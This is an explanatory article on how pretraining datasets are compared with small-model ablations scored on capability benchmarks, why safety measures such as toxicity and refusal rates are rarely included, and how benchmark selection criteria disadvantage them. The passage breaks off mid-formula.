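# Why pretraining data experiments are scored on capability alone: costs, incentives and proposed remedies

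## How pretraining datasets are tested with small models

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, developers run trillions of tokens through it and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token a little better. The text they use for this is the pretraining corpus. Much of it usually comes from the web, often through Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots dating back to 2007.

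Raw web text is full of menus, adverts, gibberish and near-identical copies of the same page, so developers filter it and must decide what each filter should remove. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives unusually full figures for Beam, a model from Reflection AI, which releases models for anyone to download. The English web text came to about 101 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates left 47 trillion, a set of hand-reviewed rules left 15 trillion, and a learned quality classifier left 6.7 trillion, less than a tenth of the original. The filtered text was then mixed with other sources. In the finished corpus, English web pages and computer code each supply about 35% of the training tokens, and scientific and technical text supplies another 24%.

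### Why small models stand in for large ones

Settling such choices by training the full model once on each version of the corpus and comparing the results is "prohibitively expensive", according to *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Beam's pretraining run, for example, occupied 6,144 Nvidia chips for 21.9 days. Comparing twenty versions of the corpus this way would occupy the same chips for more than fourteen months.

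A simple rule gives the cost of any training run. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived it by counting arithmetic operations. Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Passing one token forward through the model takes about 2N operations, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter. As the textbook chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* explains, the backward pass involves two calculations of the same size as the forward one: one for the parameters themselves, and one to carry the error signal back to the layer before. That adds 4N. So training costs about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for the whole run, while a finished model that only reads or generates text costs about 2N per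 token. (The rule leaves out a part of the cost that grows with the length of the text in view. For most training runs that part is small.)

Only 23.4 billion of Beam's 501.3 billion parameters are active on any one token, so N is 23.4 billion. With 23.8 trillion training tokens, 6ND is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Training a model with one billion parameters on 45 billion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly twelve thousand times fewer, which is few enough for a team to experiment.

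### The steps of a data ablation

In machine learning, an ablation is an experiment that changes one component of a system and keeps the rest the same. A data ablation trains otherwise identical models on different versions of a dataset, so that experimenters can attribute differences in score to the data. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives the plainest description of this routine. In it, Hugging Face, which publishes open models and datasets, recounts how it built a small model of its own.

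The team first fixes everything except the data: the number and width of the model's layers, the learning rate (how large a step each adjustment takes), the batch size, and the number of training tokens. Hugging Face's standard ablation model has about a billion parameters and trains on 45 billion tokens, which takes a day and a half on eight Nvidia H100 chips. All these settings are in one configuration file, and for a data ablation the team edits only the part that lists the data sources.

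Researchers then change one thing about the data at a time, because if two filters change at once and the score rises, nobody can tell which one caused it. Two models trained on the same data will also score differently if they start from different random parameters or are trained on the text in a different order. This spread is called seed variance. To reduce its effect, *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) trained two models on each version of its corpus, each with a different random sample of the text and different initial parameters, and averaged their scores.

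Then the team trains the models and evaluates them. The easiest measure to check is the loss, which is how badly a model predicts text, but it can be misleading. A model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on ordinary web pages because Wikipedia is easier to predict, and that doesn't make the model more capable. So teams also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Small models are bad at picking option A, B, C or D from a list, so evaluators usually compute the probability that the model assigns to each candidate answer as a continuation of the question, and correct for length so that short answers aren't favored. The model gets the point if the right answer is the most probable. The percentage of points it earns is a capability score, which measures how well the model answers questions or performs tasks, without regard to harm.

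Finally, the team makes the better version of the dataset the new baseline, which the next proposed filter has to beat. The differences between versions can be large. When Penedo's team cut their corpus down to educational pages, accuracy on a set of grade-school science questions rose from 46% to 57%.

Reflection AI used a more formal rule for picking winners. It trained a "ladder" of models, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, and fitted a curve, L(C) = aCᵇ + c, that gives the baseline's loss L for any amount of training compute C. For each new version of the data, the team used the curve to find how much compute the baseline would have needed to reach the same loss, then divided that by the compute actually spent. The ratio was 1.35 for Reflection AI's own quality classifier compared with the one from the open benchmark DataComp-LM, which means that the older classifier's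 data would have needed 35% more compute to do as well. The team treated changes of less than 5% as noise. It accepted a change if the gain held across model sizes and the change did not harm training stability or "downstream evaluations".

Small-model rankings of datasets are useful but far from certain to hold for larger models. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) ranked 25 corpora with models of 150 million parameters. For about 80% of pairs, the corpus that did better at that size also did better at a billion parameters, which is still small. Wang and colleagues found that a slight increase in the learning rate could reverse the ranking of two corpora that differed only in how strictly they had been deduplicated. Small-model rankings seem especially unreliable for deciding how strictly to filter. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that completely unfiltered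 web text was the worst of its datasets at low compute but became the best as compute grew. Reflection AI saw a milder shift when it sorted its English web text into twenty quality tiers. The smallest models did best on the top three tiers and the largest test models on the top six, so it kept nine for the real run.

Developers test datasets with small models even though the results may not carry over to large ones, because the alternative is guessing. Safety scores from small models might also fail to carry over, but capability scores have the same weakness and developers still use them.

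### Base models and assistants

A base model is a model that has only been through pretraining. It continues text rather than doing what a user asks. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives the standard example. Given a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, the base model GPT-3 produced more requests of the same kind, such as to explain the theory of gravity or the big bang to a six-year-old. This is a sensible prediction, because a line like that on the web may well sit in a list of similar lines.

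A base model responds to a request for help with a crime the same way it responds to the moon landing prompt. It may continue with more requests, a plausible forum reply, or the help itself. It will seldom refuse, because chatbot-style refusals don't usually follow such a sentence on a web page. A little prompting can change that. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) reports that two untuned base models handled both harmless and unsafe requests fairly well when a handful of sample responses, one of them a refusal, came before the user's request.

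Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. In OpenAI's version, people wrote examples of good answers and ranked several of the model's outputs from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its predictions as a reward signal. The resulting model followed instructions much better and was somewhat less toxic. The procedure took less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, but that proportion no longer holds everywhere. Beam's main post-training campaign used around 10,500 chips for four weeks, roughly double the chip-time of its pretraining. Post-training is also when developers usually teach a model to refuse.

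Researchers normally don't train the models in a data ablation past the base stage. This is not a serious problem for measuring capability, because they can compare the probabilities a base model assigns to candidate answers. For safety, whether this is a problem depends on what they want to measure.

### Four kinds of safety measurement

**Classifying the corpus text.** The makers of a corpus run a classifier or a word count over its documents. To check for social bias, Penedo and colleagues looked at which words appear alongside words for gender, religion and age, and found religious terms in phrases from dating sites. Reflection AI used automated filters to remove sexual content and personal data from Beam's corpus. These methods don't require training a language model on the corpus, so they can be used before any ablation. But they don't measure how a model behaves after training on the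 text, so their results are not safety outcomes, which are measured properties of a trained model that bear on harm.

**Some tests score a base model's continuations or likelihoods.** They require a trained model, but no post-training. In RealToxicityPrompts, which OpenAI used to compare GPT-3 with its post-trained successor, the model continues sentence openings and a separate classifier rates how toxic each continuation is. Other tests compute the probability a model assigns to existing text. Penedo's team did this for posts from 4chan and Gab, two sites known for hateful material, and found that the model trained on their general web corpus predicted the posts better than the model trained on the educational subset. They presented this as a finding about which parts of the web each corpus covers. Whether it is also a safety finding is debatable, because a model that predicts hateful text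 well might be more likely to produce it, or just better at recognising it.

**Testing for hazardous knowledge.** These tests check whether a model knows things that would help someone build a weapon. Reflection AI gave Beam several biology tests, including the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which has 200 questions on laboratory work. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only for choosing the exact set of correct ones. Beam scored 48.5%, against a reference of 33% that is itself above the median score of specialist biologists. The test covers routine laboratory knowledge, and Reflection AI treats it as background to more specialised tests on viruses and human pathogens. The company ran these tests on the finished assistant. Developers can also give a base model a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, just as they can give it one on school science,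 and the result is a capability score for which higher is worse.

To test how a corpus affects refusals, researchers must first turn each base model into a basic assistant with a short post-training run, then send it harmful requests and have a judge model (a classifier or another language model) label the replies. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* includes such a test on Gemma-2-9B, an open base model from Google. After light tuning, the model refused unsafe requests far more often if the tuning examples included refusals. Because the tuning data affects the result as well as the corpus, a fair comparison has to give every candidate identical tuning. Released assistants are no substitute for these tuned base models. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) mainly uses base models because the makers of released assistants do not disclose how they tuned them, and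 the assistants vary widely: one, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. Refusals of harmless requests also have to be measured, since a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on harmful ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* therefore gives both figures for its finished model, which refused or deflected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

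Of the four, then, only the refusal test calls for extra training on top of what a data ablation already does. Toxicity and hazardous-knowledge tests can run on the small base models as they stand, and by the cost rules they take very little computation. Suppose a toxicity test has a model read and write a million tokens in all. That costs 2N operations for each of them, against 6N for each of the 45 billion tokens in the training run. N cancels, and the test comes to about one part in 135,000 of the cost of training the model. (This leaves out the classifier that rates the output, and the people who have to set the test up.)

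The nine benchmarks that Hugging Face lists for its ablations test knowledge, reasoning, common sense, mathematics and code. Reflection AI lists loss, stability and downstream evaluations in its rule for accepting a change to the data. It does not mention safety there, although it later tested the finished model for safety at length.

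## What open data benchmarks score and what they leave out

The best-known open contest for pretraining data is DataComp-LM, or DCLM, which a large group of academic and industry researchers released in 2024. Participants compete to build a better dataset, with the model and training code fixed, whereas most machine learning contests fix the dataset.

An entrant first picks one of five scales, each named for the rough size of the model and the length of its training. At 400M-1x, entrants train a model of 412 million parameters on about 8.2 billion tokens, and at 1B-1x they train one of 1.4 billion parameters on about 28 billion. The "1x" means about twenty tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute. The other scales are 1B-5x, 7B-1x and 7B-2x, the last of which uses roughly 280 billion tokens.

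The entrant then builds a corpus. In the filtering track, all the text must come from a pool that the organisers extracted from Common Crawl. In the mixing track, the entrant may add data from other sources. The entrant trains a model on the corpus with the organisers' recipe and evaluates it on up to 53 tests. The organisers ran 416 baseline experiments in the same way to give new entrants results to beat.

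### How DCLM ranks a corpus

A corpus gets three scores. The main one is CORE, an average over 22 tasks. The others are EXTENDED, an average over all 53 tasks, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

Averaging raw accuracy would be misleading, because blind guessing gets 50% on a yes-or-no test and only 25% on a test with four options. DCLM therefore rescales each task before averaging. If a is the model's accuracy and g is the accuracy of guessing, the rescaled score is

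s = (a − g) / (1 − g)

A model that gets 40% on a four-option test scores (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20. The same 40% on a yes-or-no test scores −0.20 because it is worse than chance. Where the model has to write out the answer, chance accuracy is set to zero, so the score equals the raw accuracy. CORE is the unweighted mean of the 22 task scores, so a corpus that raises one task's score by 0.22 and leaves the others unchanged raises CORE by 0.01.

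GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019, has a CORE score of about 0.2565. If all 22 tasks had four options, that score would mean answering about 44% of the questions correctly.

The tasks cover world knowledge, common sense, language understanding, reading comprehension and symbolic problem solving. In January 2025, DCLM's project page had a table comparing finished models, and its only score columns were CORE, MMLU and EXTENDED. The table also had a column for whether each model's training data was open, so the organisers did consider some information other than capability worth including.

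### The same few tests everywhere

Three other open projects compare corpora in much the same way. FineWeb, from Penedo's team at Hugging Face, is the 15-trillion-token web corpus whose educational subset did so well on school science. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-trillion-token corpus of web pages, code, papers, books, Reddit posts and encyclopedia articles. DataDecide, from Magnusson's team, checks whether experiments on small models identify the same best corpora as experiments on larger ones.

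| Project | Models trained to compare data | Scores that decide which data is better |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 412 million to 7 billion parameters | MMLU, CORE (22 tasks), EXTENDED (53 tasks) |
| FineWeb | 1.71 billion parameters, on 28 or 350 billion tokens | ARC, CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, MMLU, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SIQA, WinoGrande |
| Dolma | 1.2 billion parameters, stopped at 150 billion tokens | ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SciQ, WinoGrande |
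| DataDecide | 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens | ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, BoolQ, CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, MMLU, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SocialIQA, WinoGrande |

ARC, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA and WinoGrande appear in all four projects, since CORE includes them too. ARC and OpenBookQA contain school-level science questions. The model has to choose the most sensible ending to a short description in HellaSwag, the better way to do an everyday physical task in PIQA, and the person or thing that a pronoun refers to in WinoGrande.

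This overlap is partly deliberate. Soldaini and colleagues gave priority to tasks that earlier language model papers had used, as well as to tasks that cover a range of capabilities and don't appear in the training text. The preference for previously used tasks makes it hard for a new test to be included, whatever it measures. Penedo's team picked tests that give stable results on small models.

Researchers use these scores to settle even routine processing choices, such as how to remove duplicates. Penedo and colleagues first removed near-duplicates across all 96 Common Crawl snapshots at once. This deleted as much as 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots, yet the resulting models hardly improved. The team then took one snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the text that had been kept and another on the text that had been removed. The model trained on the removed text scored higher.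 Samples of the data supported this result, since the kept text contained more adverts and incoherent lists of keywords. The team therefore deduplicated each snapshot separately instead.

They chose their filters the same way. They compared more than fifty statistics between a better and a worse sample of web text, drew up 16 candidate rules, trained models on the output of each, and kept three. Together the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about one point. They used that small gain to decide what went into a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. For the educational subset, they had a classifier rate pages from 0 to 5 and kept those scoring 3 or more. That cutoff gave the best compromise between tests of knowledge and reasoning, where strict filtering helped, and tests like HellaSwag, where it didn't.

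DataDecide also uses benchmark scores to define which corpus is better. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, using 25 corpora, 14 model sizes and three random seeds for each combination. For each of the 300 possible pairs of corpora, the true winner is the one whose billion-parameter models have the higher average score over ten tasks and three seeds. A small-scale experiment's accuracy is the share of pairs for which it picks the same winner. The paper is careful about what makes a prediction good and notes that its method would work with other benchmarks. But its 80% accuracy applies only to predicting results on those ten tasks, and doesn't establish whether a 150-million-parameter model can also predict which of two corpora will produce the more toxic model.

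### Where safety comes in

All four projects involve some attention to harm, except perhaps DataDecide. What differs is the object that the researchers examined.

An appendix to the DCLM paper gives results for the final model on five kinds of test, one of them RealToxicityPrompts. BBQ contains questions about people from different social groups, often with too little information to answer, and tests whether the model relies on stereotypes. WinoGender tests whether the model interprets "he" and "she" differently in sentences about occupations. For CivilComments, the model judges whether public comments are toxic, and the last test checks its output for copyrighted text. These are reasonable tests, but the researchers ran them only after they had chosen the data. A result for one model is also weak evidence about its corpus. If the model is more toxic than another company's, the cause could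 be the data, the size, the length of training or any other difference between them. The 416 baseline experiments were designed to remove this problem, but the safety appendix doesn't use them. The paper's conclusion lists fairness and safety among the directions in which others could extend the benchmark.

EXTENDED covers all 53 tasks, including two related to safety, BBQ and WinoGender, but they have very little effect on the score. Each task has a weight of one in 53, so a corpus that raised its rescaled BBQ score by 0.10 would gain less than 0.002 on EXTENDED, and another corpus could match that gain with a slightly better result on arithmetic. CORE, the score that other projects have adopted, includes neither test. BBQ and WinoGender were probably included because both can be posed as questions with a right answer, so the formula above applies to them. A toxicity rate has no right answers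 and no guessing level, and lower is better, so someone would have to decide how to put it on the same scale.

Besides the dating-site phrases already mentioned, Penedo's team found that words such as "man" and "christian" are overrepresented in FineWeb, as other researchers had found for online text generally. The associations were mostly weak. In the educational subset, the dating-site phrases are less prominent, and "man" is associated with "king" and "woman" with "pregnancy" instead. The team had already trained models on both corpora, so it would have been natural to ask whether the models differ in the same way, but the team looked for these associations only in the text. It ran its models on 4chan posts only to measure coverage.

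Some of FineWeb's filters were also relevant to harm. The team first blocked web addresses known for adult content, but they tested that blocklist in one bundle with a language filter and several quality rules, and reported that the bundle improved performance. An older corpus, C4, had discarded every page containing a word from a list of "bad words". Penedo and colleagues mention this in their review of earlier datasets, but when they test C4's filters, the ones they discuss concern punctuation, short documents, curly brackets, placeholder text and notices about cookies or JavaScript. They write that their evaluation was "by necessity limited to performance on academic benchmarks", without any instruction tuning or alignment.

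Dolma is the most instructive case because it ran a data ablation on a safety measure, the removal of toxic text. It gives the usual reason for this filtering, that a model trained on less toxic text should be less prone to produce it. Dolma trained two small classifiers, one for hateful and one for sexual content, on a public collection of toxic comments, and deleted every web sentence that scored above a threshold. A permissive threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text, and a strict one of 0.0004 removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. To choose between them, Dolma trained a model on each version and compared the two models on its usual tasks, such as HellaSwag.

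The strict toxicity filter generally gave better task scores. Dolma used the permissive one anyway, because the corpus needed about three trillion tokens and its filters overlapped very little, so each removed text the others had left. (The plan for next time was to start from more raw text and filter harder.) This was a sensible decision given the goal, but it was based only on task performance and corpus size. The task scores don't measure whether the permissive filter makes a model more toxic, or by how much, even though the filter was meant to reduce toxicity.

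Soldaini and colleagues treated personal data similarly. They searched for email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers, and tested whether it was better to delete them or replace them with a placeholder. The choice made no difference to model performance, as they had expected, since only about 0.02% of documents needed a placeholder. To test privacy, they would have had to check whether the model can be made to recite somebody's phone number, which a score on school science questions can't show. The team consulted legal and ethics experts early and changed the design of the corpus as a result, but they made decisions about harm by judgment, case by case, and used experiments only to measure performance.

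DataDecide's ten tasks include no safety test, but the project may be the most useful of the four to someone who wants to run one. Magnusson and colleagues released all their models, more than 30,000 checkpoints including those saved partway through training, and suggest that others run new evaluations on them. The release includes 75 finished models of a billion parameters, with three seeds for each of 25 corpora. The corpora include several versions of Dolma, one of them without Reddit, as well as C4 and variants of FineWeb. Someone could test whether leaving out Reddit makes a model less toxic and wouldn't have to pretrain anything. Penedo's team also released the more than 70 models from its ablations.

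### The practice in 2026

Much of the 2026 work looks similar to these four projects, which date from 2024 and 2025, even though practices in a field can change in a year or two.

*Hubs or Fringes* (Badoni, Chen and Wang, 2026) proposes selecting web pages by their site's position in the network of links between 13.9 million websites, and tests this with DCLM's pipeline at the two smallest scales. A site is central if many of the shortest paths between other sites run through it, and peripheral if few do. Facebook and Wikipedia are central, while a personal writing blog and a small travel-health advice site are peripheral. Training on half central and half peripheral text gave an average accuracy of 41.4% on a 23-task revision of CORE, against 39.8% for pages picked at random. Adding DCLM's quality classifier to this selection raised accuracy to 43.8%.

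Badoni and colleagues break their results down further than most, sorting their tasks into five categories, all of them capabilities. They found that central sites helped with symbolic reasoning, while peripheral sites helped with science and common sense. But a corpus with more social media posts could plausibly contain more abuse, and one with more obscure health advice could contain more bad medical advice. It's also possible that neither makes any difference to the trained model. The researchers could have tested this on the models from their experiment.

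CORE has spread beyond the original contest. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tests whether it helps to begin training with a small amount of special data, such as strings of correctly nested brackets, before the main corpus. At the smallest compute budget, the baseline without this phase scored 0.088 on CORE and the best of eight alternatives scored 0.108. At nine times the compute, the baseline scored 0.165 and beat all eight. The paper also uses BLiMP, a test of grammar. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) applies CORE to a family of open European models to track how they improve with compute, rather than to rank corpora. It uses 18 of the 22 tasks because an error had spoiled the other four. This kind of use also helps readers learn how to interpret CORE scores, which makes them convenient to report in the next data paper.

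Public speed contests show the incentive even more clearly. Nanochat is Andrej Karpathy's small open codebase for training a chat model from scratch. Contributors to its *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard* try to beat GPT-2's CORE score in as little training time as possible. Training GPT-2 took 168 hours in 2019. The first nanochat entry, from late January 2026, took 3.04 hours, and by 5 February the record was 2.76 hours. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that the training cost had fallen from about $43,000 to about $73.

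The middle entry on that early list took 2.91 hours and scored 0.2578, slightly below the 0.2585 of the entry it displaced. It still took the record because only time counts once a model passes GPT-2's score. The ranking gives no credit for further capability or for making a model less toxic. The early records came from changes to model size, number format and batch size, and contests like this one mainly reward engineering. An older contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, has an even narrower target, which is to bring a model's loss on FineWeb text down to a set level.

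Developers who build corpora for their own models also still select data for capability. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which presents a family of Portuguese models, compared four mixtures of educational web text and synthetic text by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each and comparing their benchmark scores. Reflection AI used small runs to vet sources for Beam's midtraining, a late stage in which developers add many smaller specialised datasets. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, each test run drew half its data from the existing mixture and half from the source being tested. One aim was to catch "undesirable interactions between data and capabilities" early. The team also looked for what it called bad data by examining the batches that made the loss jump. The procedure is well designed, and there's no obvious reason why it couldn't also catch undesirable interactions between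 data and behavior, but the team used it to look for unstable training and poor downstream performance.

Data for later training is now judged the same way. *DataPrep-Bench* (Liang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI systems can turn textbooks and other raw material into fine-tuning data in six domains, including medicine, law and finance. Its principle is that "a data preparation decision counts only if it leads to better models." Few people would disagree with that, but its effect depends on what "better" covers. The paper defines data quality as "downstream training utility" and measures it by performance on each domain's benchmarks.

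These examples show that capability-only scoring is still in use in 2026, but not how common it is. Several of them are papers that use CORE, which is a capability measure, so any search for papers that use it will find papers that score capability.

### Studies that do score data on safety

In 2026 there are at least three data ablations that measure a safety outcome, all run by researchers who set out to study safety.

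*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tests one intervention, adding safety-related text to the corpus, at different starting points in pretraining. It fine-tunes the resulting models on harmless math problems, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, and then measures the attack success rate, which is how often harmful prompts get harmful answers. With standard text generation, models did better when the safety data was introduced at the very start or a fifth of the way through. The paper also cites an earlier experiment by Korbak and colleagues, in which building human preferences into pretraining led to less toxic output than fine-tuning alone. Those models had about 100 million parameters, compared with 1.71 billion for FineWeb's ablation models, so at least one safety outcome can show up in much smaller models.

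*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) varies only the end of pretraining. One branch of a model trains on web text for its last 500 million tokens, and another trains on safety text. Both then go through identical post-training, and the paper measures how much each model's tendency to refuse harmful requests weakens during it. This is close to the refusal test described in the previous section, with the same tuning for every candidate.

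Such a comparison needs careful checks, like those in that paper. The paper searched the safety text for test prompts and found 2 of 520 from one set of harmful requests, 3 of 200 from another, and 196 of 1,000 from a third, BeaverTails, most of them exact copies. It dropped the overlapping prompts. Repetition might also have caused the effect, because the safety corpus had only 219 million tokens and the model had trained on it more than twice. A single pass, with three seeds, produced most of the same effect.

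*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) comes closest in form to an ordinary series of data ablations. It adds short first-person reflections to the documents in the corpus, so that training exposes the model to a certain kind of character from the first token. It then changes one thing at a time, as Penedo's team did with filters. The ablations move the reflections to the end of the document, put them in the third person, replace them with plain summaries, or attach them only to harmful documents or only to benign ones. Architecture, data and training settings otherwise stay the same.

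The experimental method works for safety questions, but researchers use it to test safety interventions, where a study without a safety outcome would make no sense. Teams building a general corpus make decisions about deduplication, punctuation rules and quality thresholds, any of which might unintentionally change a model's behavior. A stronger counterexample would be a general-purpose dataset whose makers report toxicity or refusals beside the benchmark average for every version they tried. With so many corpora coming out in 2025 and 2026, there may well be one, but the ablations for FineWeb, Dolma and Tucano 2 don't report results this way.

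## How choosing low-noise benchmarks works against safety tests

Teams that build general corpora choose their benchmarks before their data, largely on statistical grounds. A benchmark has to produce clear results on a small model after a short training run. Multiple-choice knowledge tests do this well. The usual measures of toxicity and refusal probably don't, so this rule could exclude them even if everyone on the team wants to measure safety.

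### The criteria for an early-signal benchmark

For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues looked for benchmarks whose scores varied little between models trained on different random samples of the same dataset, rose steadily or almost steadily during training, and were above chance for models the size of those in their ablations. *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) used much the same criteria to pick 11 "high-signal" tasks for a 10-trillion-token corpus from IBM. It tested finished models on a wider set of 20 tasks but left the extra tasks out of its ablations, partly because average accuracy on them stayed roughly flat during training.

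Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, extended the method to other languages and named the tasks that pass "early-signal" tasks. They tested 197 candidates in nine languages and kept 84. They also added a criterion, that the ranking of the models should not keep changing from one point in training to the next. Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues (2025), in *FIN-bench-v2*, a set of Finnish benchmarks, put numbers on all four criteria:

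- **Rising scores.** Spearman's ρ between training step and score is at least 0.5. It is 1 if the score rises at every step and −1 if it always falls.
- **Low noise.** The median of the last five scores beats guessing by more than three standard deviations of those scores.
- **Above chance.** The best score that any of the models reaches is higher than guessing would give.
- **Stable order.** Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they agree completely, averages at least 0.7 between each checkpoint's ranking of the models and the next one's.

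School science questions easily meet these criteria. ARC Easy has 2,376 of them, each with four options. A model trained on more text learns more facts, so its score rises. With that many questions, a few lucky guesses barely change the score.

### How safety tests would fare

A toxicity rate has no guessing level, so the noise and chance criteria can't be computed for it without a substitute for that level. There is also no reason to expect the rate to improve during training. An untrained model produces random tokens, which a toxicity classifier would mostly rate as harmless. As the model learns to write like its corpus, it also learns to write the insults found there, and the rate should settle at a level that depends on the text. Under a rule that requires scores to improve during training, a test whose results get worse and then level off looks defective.

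Tests of gender bias show a similar pattern. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Around step 1,000 of 143,000, the models shifted suddenly towards words for men. A broader test of gender stereotypes also showed bias increasing around then, though less sharply. The bias scores varied a lot between runs with different seeds, while accuracy on ordinary benchmarks was mostly consistent. The researchers suspect that the variation comes from unreliable tests, with too few or badly written questions, and not from real differences in bias between the models.

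Refusal rate fails for a different reason. Base models rarely refuse anything, so the rate would be stable across seeds but near zero for every corpus, and it couldn't be used to rank them.

Hazardous-knowledge tests should do better on these criteria, because they have right answers and a guessing level, and because models learn more as they train. But small models may not know enough to beat chance, and whether they do depends partly on the scoring. The DCLM paper, *DataComp-LM* (2024), reports that models at its 1B scale did no better than chance on MMLU when the software compared answer letters, but that a model of about that size beat chance when other software compared whole answers. A multiple-choice test of dangerous biology could presumably pass or fail the criteria depending on how it is scored.

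### Whether anyone has rejected a safety test for noise

All this is inferred from the selection criteria. FineWeb, FineWeb2 and GneissWeb do not mention trying and dropping a toxicity or refusal test when they explain their choice of tasks.

The nearest case is DCLM, whose organisers chose the 22 CORE tasks for their "low variance signal of learning, even at small scales" and left BBQ, WinoGender and a test of recognising personal data in the wider EXTENDED set. Noise may be why these were left out of CORE, but *DataComp-LM* doesn't give reasons for individual tasks. WinoGender may well be too noisy, since each of its two versions has only 60 questions and a single answer moves the score by 1.7 points. Too few questions can't be the problem with BBQ, which has 55,006. CORE itself includes a 32-question task on repeating text according to instructions, where one answer moves the score by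 about three points.

Kytöniemi and colleagues provide a partial counterexample. They trained five models of 2.15 billion parameters, four on different Finnish datasets and one on English text as a control, and applied the four criteria to a set of candidate tests. The candidates included TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and HHH alignment, which asks it to choose the more helpful, honest or harmless of two replies. Neither is on their list of excluded tasks, and they name alignment among the areas the finished suite covers. The criteria excluded MMLU and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, so they rule out some well-known capability tests but not every test related to safety.

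However, both of these tests measure whether a model can recognise a good answer, and a more capable model could get better at that without becoming any less likely to produce bad ones. BBQ scores can also reflect capability. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), a method for finding out what benchmark questions measure, gives the example of a BBQ question about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. It tests for age bias, but the model also has to keep track of who is who. *Safetywashing* (2024) found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be uncorrelated with general capability. The rising-scores criterion makes this problem worse. General capability also rises during training, so the criterion favours safety tests that overlap with it, and those tests add the least to what a developer already knows from the capability scores.

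Databricks, a data and AI company, checked its collection of benchmarks by training five models of three billion parameters on increasing amounts of text, from 20 to 500 tokens per parameter. It expected a good benchmark to rank the models in order of training compute, and removed those on which performance didn't improve steadily, including some on which it got worse. It suggested that the removed benchmarks had flaws such as disputed answers or too many near-identical questions. But it acknowledged that a benchmark might measure something that doesn't always improve with scale, in which case removing it would be a mistake. This could easily be true of toxicity benchmarks.

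### How well small models predict the better corpus

DataDecide shows what developers gain by choosing benchmarks selectively. The 80% accuracy that Magnusson and colleagues reached with 150-million-parameter models is for a ten-task average, and the tasks differ enormously in how much compute they need for a useful prediction. ARC Easy predicts the better corpus with a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the billion-parameter runs. HellaSwag needs far more than ARC Easy. BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, predicts the better corpus little better than chance until the test models are partly trained billion-parameter models.

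Even capability scores are considerably noisy. For some corpora, the standard deviation between billion-parameter models that differ only in their seed reaches 2 percentage points on most tasks. A benchmark's usefulness depends on how large this noise is relative to the differences between corpora. MMLU predicts well because its scores hardly vary between seeds, and ARC Easy does because its scores differ widely between corpora.

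Changing how a test is scored can help as much as changing the test. Suppose a better corpus raises a model's probability for the right answer from 10% to 30%, while a wrong answer stays at 40%. The model still gets the question wrong, so accuracy doesn't change, even though the probability of the right answer has tripled. Magnusson's team found that in small experiments, continuous measures like this probability predicted the better corpus at least as well as accuracy did. On two code-writing benchmarks that were too hard for the small models, using them raised the share of correct choices between corpora from near chance to about 80%. Two math benchmarks showed no such gain. If the team had used accuracy alone, it might have discarded the code benchmarks as useless at that scale. Safety tests might be discarded by the same mistake, since some of them can also be scored with likelihoods.

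The 80% figure counts a wrong choice that loses a tenth of a point the same as one that loses ten points. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculated the most that a choice could lose when only the share of correctly ranked pairs is known. With K options and pairwise accuracy A, the limit is (1 − A) × K(K − 1)/2, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible loss. For 25 corpora and an accuracy of 0.8, the formula gives 60, so the accuracy figure alone doesn't rule out even the largest possible loss. This is a worst case, and most of the wrong choices are probably between corpora that score nearly the same.

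### How many prompts and seeds a comparison needs

The following example is illustrative, and its toxicity rates and seed variances are invented. A model trained on one corpus gives toxic continuations to 5% of prompts, and a model trained on another gives them to 4%. The number of independent prompts needed per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

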